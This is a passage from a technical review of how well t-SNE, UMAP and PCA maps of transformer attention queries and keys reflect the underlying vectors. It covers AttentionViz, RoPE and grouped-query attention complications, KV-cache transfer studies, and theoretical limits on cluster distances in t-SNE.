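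Chen tried seven values of c: 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1.25, 2.5 and 5. This grid is coarse because the relative scale of the queries and keys depends on c squared, so going from 1.25 to 2.5 shrinks the key cloud by a factor of four relative to the queries. In the two heads that Chen shows at several values of c, the value chosen using the scaled weighted correlation gave overlapping clouds. But overlap alone is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because the translation step makes the two means coincide whatever c is. Chen also leaves open whether the correlation between dot product and distance is the best measure of a map's quality.

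A good c also doesn't determine the geometry of the head, because versions of the head that produce the same attention can still have different angles and distances, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. For a head with 64 coordinates, the invertible matrices that leave attention unchanged have 64² = 4,096 free parameters. With RoPE there are only 64, one rotation and one scaling for each of the 32 pairs of coordinates, according to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026). *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds the same reduced set. AttentionViz fixes one of these parameters, the overall scale, and leaves the rest as training set them.

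### What the correlations measure

Yeh and colleagues used rank correlations between cosine distance and dot product to check that distance can stand in for attention. The correlations averaged −0.938 for BERT, with one head reaching −0.983, and were weaker for the other models.

These figures almost certainly describe the 64-dimensional vectors rather than the finished map. Yeh and colleagues use "joint embedding" for both, but cosine distance makes little sense on a t-SNE plot because it compares directions from the origin, and the origin of a t-SNE plot has no meaning. They also discuss cosine and Euclidean distance as options for the input to t-SNE and UMAP. The correlations therefore support the claim that the adjusted vectors are a reasonable starting point, but they don't measure any distortion added by going from 64 dimensions to two, which could be large.

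Another weakness is that a correlation for a whole head compares pairs from different queries, while attention compares only keys for the same query. For example, ten queries might have two keys each, with dot products that differ a lot between queries but only slightly between the two keys of one query. If the distances order the queries correctly but the nearer key always has the smaller dot product of the two, the rank correlation is still −0.98. Real heads are unlikely to be this extreme, but computing the correlation separately for each query and then averaging would be a more direct test.

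### Pairs that never meet

t-SNE treats all the dots on a joint map alike and compares each with all the others. The model compares far fewer. Suppose a map shows 200 sentences of 25 tokens each, which matches the size of AttentionViz's language maps. It has 5,000 queries and 5,000 keys, or nearly 50 million pairs of dots:

| Kind of pair | Number | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two queries or two keys | 24,995,000 | 50.0% |
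| Query and key from different sentences | 24,875,000 | 49.8% |
| Query and a later key from the same sentence | 60,000 | 0.12% |
| Query and its own or an earlier key from the same sentence | 65,000 | 0.13% |

BERT computes attention weights only for the pairs in the last two rows, about one pair in 400. GPT-2 attends only to the current token and earlier ones, so it computes weights only for the pairs in the last row, about one in 770. Yeh and colleagues mention this restriction but don't discuss its effect on the map, so the consequences below are inferences from the method.

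Keys from different sentences never compete for attention, because each softmax covers only one text. Adding the same vector to every key in a sentence leaves the attention weights unchanged, even if each sentence gets a different vector. Attention therefore doesn't determine where one sentence's keys lie relative to another's. Their relative position still carries some information, since the same matrix W_K produced both sets of keys. A query that lies close to a key from another sentence would probably match it if both occurred in one text with their vectors unchanged. In practice the vectors would change with the context, and other keys might match better.

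On a GPT-2 map, a query can also sit right beside the key of a later word in its own sentence. The attention weight between them is exactly zero, because the causal mask removes the keys of later tokens before the softmax. The map does not distinguish such a pair from one with strong attention. AttentionViz partly addresses this by letting users draw lines on the plot from each token to the two keys with its largest attention weights. These lines show which neighbours actually interact.

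The model never computes similarities between two queries or between two keys, but these affect the layout as much as query-key similarities do. In the scaling table, the cosine between a query and a key rises with their dot product at every value of c, so the rank correlation between query-key distance and dot product is −1 in all three rows. Yet at c = 2 a key's nearest neighbours are other keys, and t-SNE would build the map mostly from those neighbours. The map can therefore hide which queries match which keys even when the correlation is perfect.

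Maps of text and images have the same problem. CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as vectors in one space, puts the two kinds of vector in separate regions. In *ModalChorus*, Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that standard projections such as t-SNE show relations between the two kinds poorly, and that earlier methods for combining them wrongly treat distances within and between kinds alike. Their projection is designed to preserve the actual distances among texts and among images, but only the rank order of the distances between a text and an image. By their measurements, it preserved neighbours across the two kinds better than the standard methods did. This approach might suit queries and keys, because the rank order of keys for a query matters more than their exact distances, but Ye and colleagues tested only texts and images.

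### RoPE and shared keys

The models in AttentionViz date from before two changes that are now common in language models, and both complicate key translation.

With RoPE, the vector v has to be added to the keys after the rotation. If it is added before, RoPE rotates v along with each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the extra term in the score varies from key to key and no longer cancels. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) derives this term for models that add a constant bias to their keys before the rotation.

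For a single pair of coordinates that rotates at 1 radian per token, with q = (1, 0) and v = (1, 0) before rotation, the extra term in the dot product is the cosine of the distance in tokens. It equals 1.00 for the token itself, 0.54 one token back, −0.42 two tokens back and −0.99 three tokens back, so it favours the nearest tokens. A map made this way would represent a head with different attention. Adding v after the rotation avoids the problem, since every key then gains the same vector. Query-key scaling is safe at either stage, because multiplying by a number and rotating give the same result in either order.

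The other change is grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys to save memory. Llama 3.1 70B has eight query heads for each key head. Adding v to the shared keys still leaves attention unchanged in all eight heads, but the eight query clouds may have different means, and a single v can match the keys' mean to only one of them. A single map of the whole group would then leave most of the query clouds centred away from the keys.

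Scaling creates the same conflict. If the shared keys have a norm of 8 and the queries in two heads have norms of 4 and 16, equalising the query and key norms requires c = 1.41 for the first head and c = 0.71 for the second.

The simplest way around this is to plot a separate map for each query head, with its own copy of the keys and its own v and c. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* took a similar approach with three query heads that share a key head, computing the cosines separately for each query head. The same keys may form different patterns on separate maps, even though the model computes them only once.

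## What query and key maps have been used to show

Researchers have used most published maps of queries and keys to form ideas, which they then supported with calculations on the full vectors or experiments on the model. The few conclusions that rest on a map alone are the least secure.

### Recognising what a head does

Yeh and colleagues looked through the maps of every head in their models for shapes that stood out. In the t-SNE maps of BERT, several heads in layer 3 formed spirals. When they coloured the points of one spiral (head 9) by position in the sentence, position increased from the outside to the inside. Line diagrams of individual sentences showed that tokens in this head attend to the next token.

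The maps of other heads showed many small clumps. Yeh and colleagues coloured the tokens in these maps by position modulo 5, so the 1st, 6th and 11th tokens share a colour, which makes small offsets easy to see. The clumps also indicated positional heads, often with a tighter pattern than the spirals.

The paper doesn't explain in detail how these shapes arise, but the way t-SNE works suggests an answer. In a next-token head, the query at position 5 should lie near the key at position 6. If the head also attends somewhat to the positions on either side, adjacent positions share neighbours and the points form a chain, which t-SNE can lay out as a curve. If the head attends almost only to position 6, each query and its matching keys have little affinity to anything else and form a clump. Yeh and colleagues also link the spirals to the position vectors fed into the model, which lie on a helix-like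 curve in the original transformer. BERT learns its position vectors instead of using that fixed curve, so the link would need to be tested separately for BERT.

Where queries and keys overlapped heavily, tokens typically attended to themselves and to other copies of the same word. Most shapes stayed much the same across text datasets, so they were less likely to be accidents of a particular sample. In one exception, queries and keys formed layered bands in some later BERT heads, but only when the input was pairs of sentences from a test of whether the first implies the second. The line diagrams for these heads showed attention concentrated on the start, middle and end of the text.

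The findings about colour came from PCA. Yeh and colleagues gave the image model ViT-32 synthetic images with gradients of colour and brightness. One head's map ordered black-and-white patches by brightness and another's ordered coloured patches by hue, regardless of their position in the image. Attention heatmaps confirmed that patches attended most to others of the same colour or brightness. A third head's map arranged patches by stripe frequency along one axis and stripe angle along the other, but Yeh and colleagues don't name the projection used for it. Meaningful axes are natural in PCA but would be a coincidence in t-SNE, because rotating a t-SNE map doesn't change the value of its objective function.

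The most thorough check was of a "look at self" head in ViT-32 (layer 0, head 8). Its map contained scattered tight pairs, each made up of one patch's query and key, and a heatmap showed a patch attending only to itself. Yeh and colleagues then found a correlation of 0.94 between the head's query and key matrices. If the two matrices were identical, every token's query would equal its key, and no other key of the same length could have a larger dot product with that query.

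The correlation test needs no map, and researchers could run it on every head. But it can miss "look at self" heads, because doubling one coordinate of every query and halving it in every key lowers the correlation between the matrices without changing attention.

In GPT-2, Yeh and colleagues noticed that many heads direct most of their attention to the first token, especially in later layers. Vig and Belinkov had already mentioned this briefly. The evidence comes from the attention weights rather than the shape of the map, and averaging the weight on the first token would give the same result. Averaging the weight on the next token would also identify next-token heads, but the map can reveal them without anyone having to think of them beforehand. However, the paper confirms its shapes with examples and doesn't count how many spirals were positional or how many positional heads had no spiral.

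Four specialists tried the finished tool, and several found the overview of all heads its most valuable feature. One specialist, who had asked whether to trust the plots, liked the spirals but worried about the distortion that t-SNE and UMAP introduce. Yeh and colleagues concluded that visual findings should lead to interventions on the model. The specialists suggested some experiments, such as removing the position vectors to see how the spirals change, or mapping an untrained model. The paper reports neither. Mapping an untrained model would give a useful baseline, because a shape that also appears with random weights can't be a result of training.

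### Wrong tokens beside right ones

Peng and colleagues used t-SNE to study why language models rank some wrong tokens highly. When they asked Llama 3 8B for black-and-white animals, its top token was "P", which leads to "Panda". "Q" also ranked high, although it hardly ever leads to a correct answer. The vocabulary key for "Q" is similar to the one for "P", probably because both are capital letters.

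On their maps for three prompts, Peng and colleagues marked which of the 100 highest-ranked tokens led to correct answers. The query lay near several correct keys. Some incorrect keys lay close to these, and were nearer to the query than other correct keys. They took this as a sign that a token can rank highly just because it resembles a top token.

The query's position on such a map is weak evidence. t-SNE gives every point the same effective number of neighbours, so it would tend to place the query near some keys even if all of them were far away. The dot products already show which keys match the query best.

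Peng and colleagues then tested the idea without the map. They used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the full vocabulary vectors into 1,024 clusters. For 60 prompts in 12 categories, they took the tokens ranked 11 to 100 and separated those that shared a cluster with a top-10 token from the rest. Llama completed an answer from each token, and GPT-4o judged whether it was correct. (A manual check of 600 judgements found 94.7% of them right.) Six of the categories show the range:

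| Category | Accuracy, same cluster as a top token | Accuracy, other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical objects | 49.2% | 71.8% |
| Scientists | 50.6% | 64.2% |
| Sports leagues | 50.1% | 60.4% |
| Countries | 61.7% | 68.6% |
| Landmarks | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Cities | 65.5% | 69.9% |

Rank can't explain the lower accuracy, because the tokens that shared a cluster with a top token ranked slightly higher on average than the others. For scientists, their mean rank was 52.7, compared with 58.5.

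The result also held up well when Peng and colleagues varied the method. The difference had the same sign in all 12 categories when they used five sampled answers per token instead of the single most likely one, and in 11 when they ran k-means a second time. With another model, OLMo 7B, it had the same sign in 10, though for landmarks and countries the difference was less than one percentage point. The tables for the second k-means run and for OLMo list identical group sizes in six categories, despite different models and vocabularies, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. Peng and colleagues say they chose k-means because its clusters are all the same size, but ordinary k-means doesn't guarantee this.

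They also tried moving tokens down the ranking if their cluster was already represented higher up. This raised mean average precision, a score that rewards correct answers near the top of a list, by 0.3 to 1.6 points in all 12 categories. The gains are small but consistent with the explanation. None of this evidence depends on the t-SNE plot, which illustrates the problem.

### An argument against retrieval

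*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) uses separation between queries and keys as evidence about how a model works. The paper studies a type of layer that can replace standard attention and contains a small network that keeps training while the model runs, with keys as inputs and values as targets. The layer then feeds each query into the updated network to get its output. The usual interpretation is that the network memorises which value belongs to which key, and that the query retrieves a stored value.

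Liu and colleagues ran t-SNE on the queries and keys from each layer of a model that generates new views of a scene, and found that the two formed clearly separate clouds. They argued from this that the network receives queries unlike the keys it trained on, and so can't reliably retrieve anything.

The plot alone is weak support for this. Liu and colleagues contrast their layers with standard attention, where they say queries and keys share the same space. But queries and keys also form separate clouds in most ordinary attention heads, and those heads can still find matching keys. Separation may matter more in the layers they studied, because there is no softmax to cancel a constant shift in the scores, and because a network can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. Even so, a gap on a t-SNE map doesn't show how unfamiliar the queries are or how badly the network handles them.

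The substitution test is much more informative. Liu and colleagues used the key in place of the query when computing the output. In another test, they reversed the direction of the inner training, so that the network got worse at matching keys to values. They ran both tests on three models:

| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis, image quality in dB (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
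|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Inner training reversed | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |

Perplexity here measures how poorly a language model predicts text, and is not the t-SNE setting of the same name. Neither change did much harm, and both slightly improved the language model. If the layer worked by looking up stored values, both changes should have done serious damage.

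Liu and colleagues say they retrained from scratch the models with reversed inner training, but they don't say whether they did the same for the models without separate queries. If they did, the result shows that a model can learn to work without separate queries, but not that the original model made no use of them.

They also prove that layers of this type, with a linear final step and no bias, can be rewritten as linear attention, a form of attention without the softmax. In that form, queries and keys don't need to be similar. The argument against memorisation depends on this proof and the experiments, and would be just as strong without the t-SNE plot. The plot also comes from the view-synthesis model, so it doesn't show what the queries and keys look like in the language model.

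### Images and text

Models that read both images and text use the same matrices to turn image patches and words into keys. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) investigated why such models often rely too much on the text in *MaLoRA*. When they used t-SNE to map keys from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image keys and text keys formed separate groups. (The figure's caption calls the vectors "hidden representations", but the text describes them as keys.) They suggest that queries, which the model learned mainly from text, match text keys better, so images get too little attention.

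Their check on the separation is a good one. They measured how much the distributions of image and text keys differ, then split each kind in two and compared the halves as a baseline. With maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is near zero when two samples come from the same distribution, the results in decoder layer 1 on the MMBench-EN benchmark were:

| Model | Image vs text | Image vs image | Text vs text |
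|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A second measure gave the same pattern. The separation is therefore real in the full vectors, and the plot isn't needed to establish it.

Neither the plot nor the measurements include queries, so they do not establish whether the separation causes the text bias. Suppose the image keys have the same distribution as the text keys, but shifted by a constant vector v. For a query q, the shift changes every image key's score by q·v/√d. If that change is −2, the attention on each image key falls by a factor of 7.4 relative to the text keys. If it is +2, the attention rises by the same factor, and if v is perpendicular to q, the attention stays the same. The gap between the image and text keys can be equally wide in all three cases.

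Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to bring the two distributions closer. Their method had the best or joint-best score in all 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and the groups overlapped more on a new t-SNE map. The overlap is unsurprising, since the training penalised differences between the distributions. The method also gives image and text keys their own trainable components, so the better scores alone don't prove that bringing the distributions closer helped.

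Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Modality Gap in KV-Cache Communication via Visually Conditioned Planning*, studied a related problem in which a vision-language model processes an image and passes its KV cache (the stored keys and values) to a language model that can't process images. A small trained network called a projector converts the cache for the receiving model. With two 4-billion-parameter models, accuracy on the MMStar benchmark was 51.3%, compared with 64.7% for the vision-language model alone.

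On t-SNE maps, the two models' keys for text tokens overlapped, while the keys for image tokens lay apart from the text-token keys before and after conversion. Li and colleagues followed this up with three kinds of measurement.

The first was linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares the pattern of similarities within one set of vectors with the pattern in another. For keys, the vision-language model's text tokens scored 0.95 against the language model's text tokens, while its image tokens scored only 0.34, or 0.31 after conversion. These scores don't test what the map appears to show, because CKA first subtracts the mean of each set. Adding the same large vector to every key in a set gives a second set whose CKA with the original is exactly 1, even though a map could show the two sets as separate groups.

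CKA also requires each item in one set to have a partner in the other. Pairing is easy when two models read the same text, but an image patch has no corresponding word. Li and colleagues don't explain in their description of the analysis how they paired patches with words, and arbitrary pairing would lower the score. With two 8B models, the text keys also partly separated on the map. Li and colleagues report CKA values for two 4B models and for mixed pairs, but not for two 8B models.

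Next, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that test what information can be read from a set of vectors, to identify one of eight colours in pictures of simple objects. Averaged over layers, their accuracy was 64.4% with the original model and 49.2% after conversion. Conversion therefore makes visual information harder to read, but the probe results don't show whether the distance between image and text keys is responsible.

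Finally, they measured attention directly and found that only about 10% of the receiving model's attention went to the transferred cache. They attribute this to a mismatch between the model's queries and the image keys. The 10% figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because attention sinks can take up a large share of attention even in ordinary text.

To improve the transfer, Li and colleagues had the vision-language model write a short plan after looking at the image, and passed on the plan's cache too. They then varied which parts of the cache the receiving model could use:

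| Parts of the cache available | MathVerse | MMStar | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 33.0% | 41.4% | 45.5% |
| Question and image | 58.9% | 54.3% | 59.4% |
| Question and plan | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Question, image and plan | 63.3% | 67.4% | 63.0% |

The plan was more useful than the image cache, but adding the image cache to the question still raised accuracy by 13 to 26 percentage points. The receiving model can use the image values only by attending to the image keys, so keys that lie far from the text keys on a map can still receive useful attention.

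### Caches from different models

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) also passed caches between models, but both of their models read text. They trained a small network to convert Qwen3-4B's cache into a form that Qwen3-0.6B could use, then plotted the two original caches and the converted one with t-SNE. From the plot, they concluded that the original caches are far apart and that the converted cache lies inside the smaller model's region but fills only part of it. They interpret the unfilled part as a sign that the larger model's information can't fully cover the smaller model's.

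The distance between the original caches means little, because even two models that behave identically can have very different keys. The converted cache unsurprisingly lies in the right region, because the network was trained to put it there. The third conclusion depends on comparing areas on a t-SNE map, which may not reflect how widely the vectors are spread. Even a real difference in spread could have another cause, since networks trained to minimise average error often produce outputs that vary less than their targets.

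Fu and colleagues support their interpretation by noting that the two models tend to answer different questions correctly. They also tested a full system that merges the two caches instead of replacing one with the other. Its average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2% higher than the individual models' and about 3.1 to 5.4% higher than when the models exchanged text. These results are good evidence that one model can use information from another's cache, but they don't confirm that the converted cache covers only part of the smaller model's space.

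### Keys during generation

A model's keys can also change as it generates text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PatternKV*, used t-SNE to plot each head's keys over a single run. The keys drifted smoothly, and each head followed its own path. They concluded that the direction of this gradual drift is hard to predict, and they point to RoPE as a likely contributor.

Gradual drift is plausible, since RoPE alone makes otherwise identical keys more similar at nearby positions than at distant ones. The different paths are less informative, because each head has its own key matrix and t-SNE can draw a path in a different direction for the same data if it starts from a different layout. Computing the average cosine between keys 1, 10 or 100 tokens apart, before and after the rotation, would measure the drift more directly and show how much of it comes from RoPE.

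The map helped motivate PatternKV, which compresses the cache by storing each key as its difference from the closest of a set of typical vectors. The method adds new typical vectors as the text grows. With 2 bits per number, Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 45.3 on long-text tasks, compared with 46.6 without compression and 42.5 to 44.8 with four rival methods. PatternKV evidently works well, but it could do so even if the keys moved in jumps, as long as it added new vectors often enough.

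*Mixing Importance with Diversity* (2025) uses PCA to compare two compression methods that discard part of the cache, plotting the keys that each one keeps in one head for one image question. The new method kept a visibly broader range of keys. PCA suits this comparison better than t-SNE because it doesn't stretch some regions and shrink others, although it can hide differences along the directions it leaves out. One head and one question aren't enough to show that the pattern is general. To support its claim that heads differ in how redundant their keys are, the paper averages the cosine similarity between keys in each head over 100 samples from each benchmark, without projecting them.

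## Distances and gaps between clusters

At ordinary settings, a clear gap on a t-SNE map usually means that the points on one side have few near neighbours on the other. The width of the gap is a poor guide to the distance between the groups in the original space. Groups can also swap places with little effect on how well the map fits the data, so two groups that lie side by side aren't necessarily more alike than two at opposite edges.

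### Why the objective leaves distances open

Affinities fall off so quickly with distance that they hardly distinguish a distant group from a very distant one. The Gaussian's height is 1 at the centre, exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², at 10σ, and exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, at 20σ. The last two values are effectively zero, and software that keeps only the nearest neighbours sets them to exactly zero.

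When p is zero, the cost of a pair, p log(p/q) − p + q, reduces to q, which depends on where the two dots are on the map and not on how far apart the vectors are. Suppose a red group is close to a blue group in the data and far from a green one, but no affinities link the three. If the blue and green groups have the same size and shape on the map, swapping them does not change the total cost.

Repulsion still pushes groups apart, but it weakens as they separate. Suppose pairs from different groups account for 2% of the map's total affinity. Doubling the distance between the groups cuts that share to about 0.5% and lowers the objective by 0.015. Doubling it again lowers the objective by 0.004, and moving the groups infinitely far apart would lower it by only another 0.001. The groups' final positions therefore depend heavily on their starting positions and on how long the algorithm ran.

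### The starting layout

*Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (Kobak and Linderman, 2021) illustrates this with 7,000 points placed around a circle with a little noise. From a random start, t-SNE turned the circle into a knot. From a PCA start, with every other setting the same, it drew a circle.

They then re-examined a comparison by Becht and colleagues, who had credited UMAP with preserving global structure better than t-SNE. The software in that comparison gave UMAP an informative start, computed with a method called Laplacian eigenmaps, and t-SNE a random one. Kobak and Linderman ran both methods with both kinds of start on the same three collections of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. They measured the correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. They also measured how well maps of random subsets of 200,000 cells agreed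 with the map of the full dataset:

| Method and start | Correlation of distances, three datasets | Agreement between maps, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.32, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.06 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.59, 0.66, 0.28 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.92 |
| UMAP, random | 0.41, 0.38, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.22 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.70, 0.57, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.98, 0.49 |

UMAP's apparent advantage over t-SNE came from its starting layout. Starting t-SNE from a PCA layout also made its maps far more reproducible, but reproducible maps can still distort distances. In the third dataset, the agreement between maps was 0.92, while the correlation between map distances and real distances was only 0.28.

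In *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, Kobak and Berens (2019) argue that a random start is more likely than a PCA start to impose an arrangement on the data, because the arrangement of clusters often depends strongly on the random seed. They also found that a PCA start doesn't lead to a worse final value of the objective. These are reasons to start from PCA, but any large-scale arrangement that survives then comes mainly from PCA. Groups that differ only along the third principal component start on top of each other, and their final arrangement may be as arbitrary as after a random start.

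### Perplexity

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested whether adjusting perplexity could make t-SNE recover the distances between clusters. They used three Gaussian clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities the clusters looked equally spaced, but at a perplexity of 50 the map gave a good sense of the real spacing. When they increased the clusters to 200 points each, none of the perplexities they tried did so.

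The definition of perplexity explains the difference. In a cluster of 50, each point has only 49 other points around it. To reach 50 effective neighbours, t-SNE has to give some affinity to points in other clusters, and the closer cluster gets more of it. In a cluster of 200, a point can have 100 effective neighbours within the cluster, so the affinities contain almost no information about the other clusters.

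Perplexity would therefore have to exceed the size of the clusters, which is impractical for large clusters and can merge small ones. For single-cell data, Kobak and Berens recommend a smaller increase, to about 1% of the sample size, or 100 for a map of 10,000 points. They found that this helps preserve structure at intermediate scales, while starting from PCA helps preserve it at the largest scale.

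### Gaps where the data have none

Low perplexity can also create clusters that aren't in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters. The map seemed to show dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2, but the points were spread fairly evenly at 30. A gap that appears only at very low perplexity is therefore weak evidence of a real division.

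Even with ordinary settings, t-SNE can split a connected shape and create false gaps between its parts. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization*, projected a three-dimensional model of a mammoth onto a plane. Several popular methods broke connected parts of the animal into separate clusters, and the t-SNE and UMAP results looked little like a mammoth.

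The starting layout can cause the same problem. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* gives an example from UMAP, in which a random starting layout split one type of immune cell into two groups on opposite sides of another cluster. The two groups shared many neighbours, so the gap was artificial. A poor starting layout can also leave related groups stuck apart in t-SNE.

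Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *DRtool*, describe over-clustering as a common problem that untrained users often miss. They developed a test for whether two groups on a map are really separate.

### Clear gaps from weak clusters

A gap can also be real but greatly exaggerated. To measure how well clusters are separated, Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

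(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for a dataset is the average over all points. A score near 1 means that clusters are tight and far apart, and 0 means that they are hardly separate.

Their Theorem 3 applies to any dataset with a well-defined silhouette score and at least two points in every cluster. For any ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times as large but for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps, meaning all the layouts at which gradient descent can come to rest. This holds at every perplexity.

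The proof relies on additive invariance, the fact that adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change the affinities. Take two equal clusters whose points coincide within each cluster, with a distance of 1 between the clusters. The best possible map puts each cluster on a single spot and matches the affinities perfectly. Adding a constant to the squared distances changes the data but not this map:

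| Constant added | Distance within a cluster | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score, data | Silhouette score, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.05 | 0.005 | 1 |

In the last row, points in different clusters are only half a percent farther apart than points in the same cluster, yet the map still shows perfect separation.

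Bergam and colleagues also built an "impostor" of a real dataset, a standard set of 2,638 blood cells described by 50 numbers each. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and constructed points with the resulting distances. If the largest squared distance shrinks to 0.01, for example, all the new distances lie between 1 and 1.005, and no way of grouping the cells can score above 0.005. The t-SNE maps of the real cells and the impostor were essentially indistinguishable.

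Each cell in the impostor has the same nearest neighbour as in the original, the same second-nearest, and so on. The impostor's map is therefore as accurate as the original's about which cells belong together, but neither map shows how strongly the groups are separated.

Clusters can be real even when their silhouette score is low, though. For example, if two Gaussian clouds in 64 dimensions have a variance of 1 in every coordinate and centres 6 apart, a flat boundary halfway between the centres puts 99.9% of the points on the correct side. But two points from the same cloud are typically 11.3 apart and two from different clouds 12.8 apart, so the silhouette score is only about 0.12. Nearly all of a point's closest neighbours come from its own cloud, so t-SNE would probably draw two distinct groups. The plot would be right that there are two groups, but would make them look much farther apart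 than they are.

The most extreme impostors can't occur among the queries and keys of one head, because an impostor of n points may need up to n − 1 dimensions, and in 64 dimensions at most 65 points can all be equally far from each other. The 64-dimensional clouds are a more realistic example of how much a map of queries and keys could exaggerate.

### Similar data, different maps

Bergam and colleagues' Theorem 5 describes the opposite problem, that nearly identical datasets can produce very different maps. For any two maps of n points that t-SNE can produce, there are two datasets, one for each map, whose corresponding squared distances differ by at most a factor of 1 ± ε, however small ε is.

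They demonstrated this with 200 points that were all equally far from each other, a shape called a regular simplex. Changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced strikingly different maps. Because t-SNE ignores the part that all squared distances share, it treats squared distances of 1 and 1.01 exactly like 0 and 1. When all distances are nearly equal, tiny differences between them determine the whole map, even if those differences are only noise.

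The theorem applies to specially constructed datasets close to a simplex, so it doesn't mean that every t-SNE map changes completely after a small change to the data. Bergam and colleagues point out, however, that many high-dimensional datasets come close to this condition. In 64 dimensions the distances still vary noticeably, so a map of a head should be less fragile than the 200-point example, though how much less would have to be measured.

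### Clusters that t-SNE misses

Data can contain clusters even when a t-SNE map shows no gaps between them. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, give five example datasets of 58,000 to 11 million points. They sorted each dataset's affinities by cluster and found clear blocks, with most high affinities inside the clusters. Even after 10,000 steps, ten times the default, t-SNE showed none of the main clusters. Three maps each looked like a single diamond full of small fragments, one was nearly a ball, and one was a tangle.

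On the three smallest datasets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, map curves with lighter tails, and two other optimisation algorithms. None of these changes revealed the main clusters. The other algorithms often minimised t-SNE's objective better, but the picture didn't improve. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the clusters clearly even though its layouts scored worse on t-SNE's objective, so better optimisation of that objective wouldn't have helped on these datasets.

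The perplexities were small for datasets of this size. Even 150 is 0.26% of 58,000 points, well below the 1% that Kobak and Berens suggest, so the experiments do not show whether larger values would have worked on the smallest dataset.

Yang and colleagues also checked the conditions behind the proofs that t-SNE reveals clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger's proof requires a minimum affinity between any two points in the same cluster. In a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within clusters fell below this minimum. In two artificial datasets with curved clusters, over 90% did. This happens because points at opposite ends of a long cluster aren't neighbours, even if a chain of neighbours connects them. Even the handwritten digits failed Arora and colleagues' separation condition. t-SNE often separates such digits well anyway, so it can reveal clusters when the data don't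 meet these conditions.

A few added points can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the others, the clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than they are to each other, so it becomes their nearest neighbour and pulls them together. The effect persisted with 5,000 points.

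They also tested vectors from the language model RoBERTa for 2,225 news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points that linked the topics could halve the silhouette score of the articles on the map. They chose these points to cause damage, so the result shows that such damage is possible, not how often it happens in practice.

### What no flat map can preserve

Some neighbourhoods can't be drawn correctly in a plane by any method. A dot can have at most five others within a given radius that are all more than that radius from each other. A key that matches six very different queries therefore can't be closer to all six on the map than they are to each other.

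Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, generalise this idea. They represent a dataset as a graph, with lines joining neighbouring points. A map recovers the graph if all neighbours are closer than some threshold and all non-neighbours are at least that far apart. For all but a tiny fraction of graphs with n points, recovering the graph takes at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions in Euclidean space. That is more than 13 dimensions for 200 points and more than 666 for 10,000.

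These figures are for typical graphs, which in this sense join about half of all possible pairs. t-SNE works with much sparser neighbourhoods, for which Snoeck and colleagues prove a far weaker lower limit on the number of dimensions, one that grows more slowly than the logarithm of n. For 10,000 points with 90 neighbours each, their formula gives about 1.5 dimensions, which doesn't rule out a two-dimensional map. The theory shows that the problem gets worse as datasets grow, but it doesn't measure the errors on a map of this size.

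Snoeck and colleagues found that even in a model where points link mostly within clusters, the number of dimensions needed to preserve neighbourhoods usually grows with the number of points. They stress that their results concern local neighbourhoods, not the overall division into clusters. A map can therefore show the right clusters and still place many points beside the wrong neighbours.

### The dispute over single-cell maps

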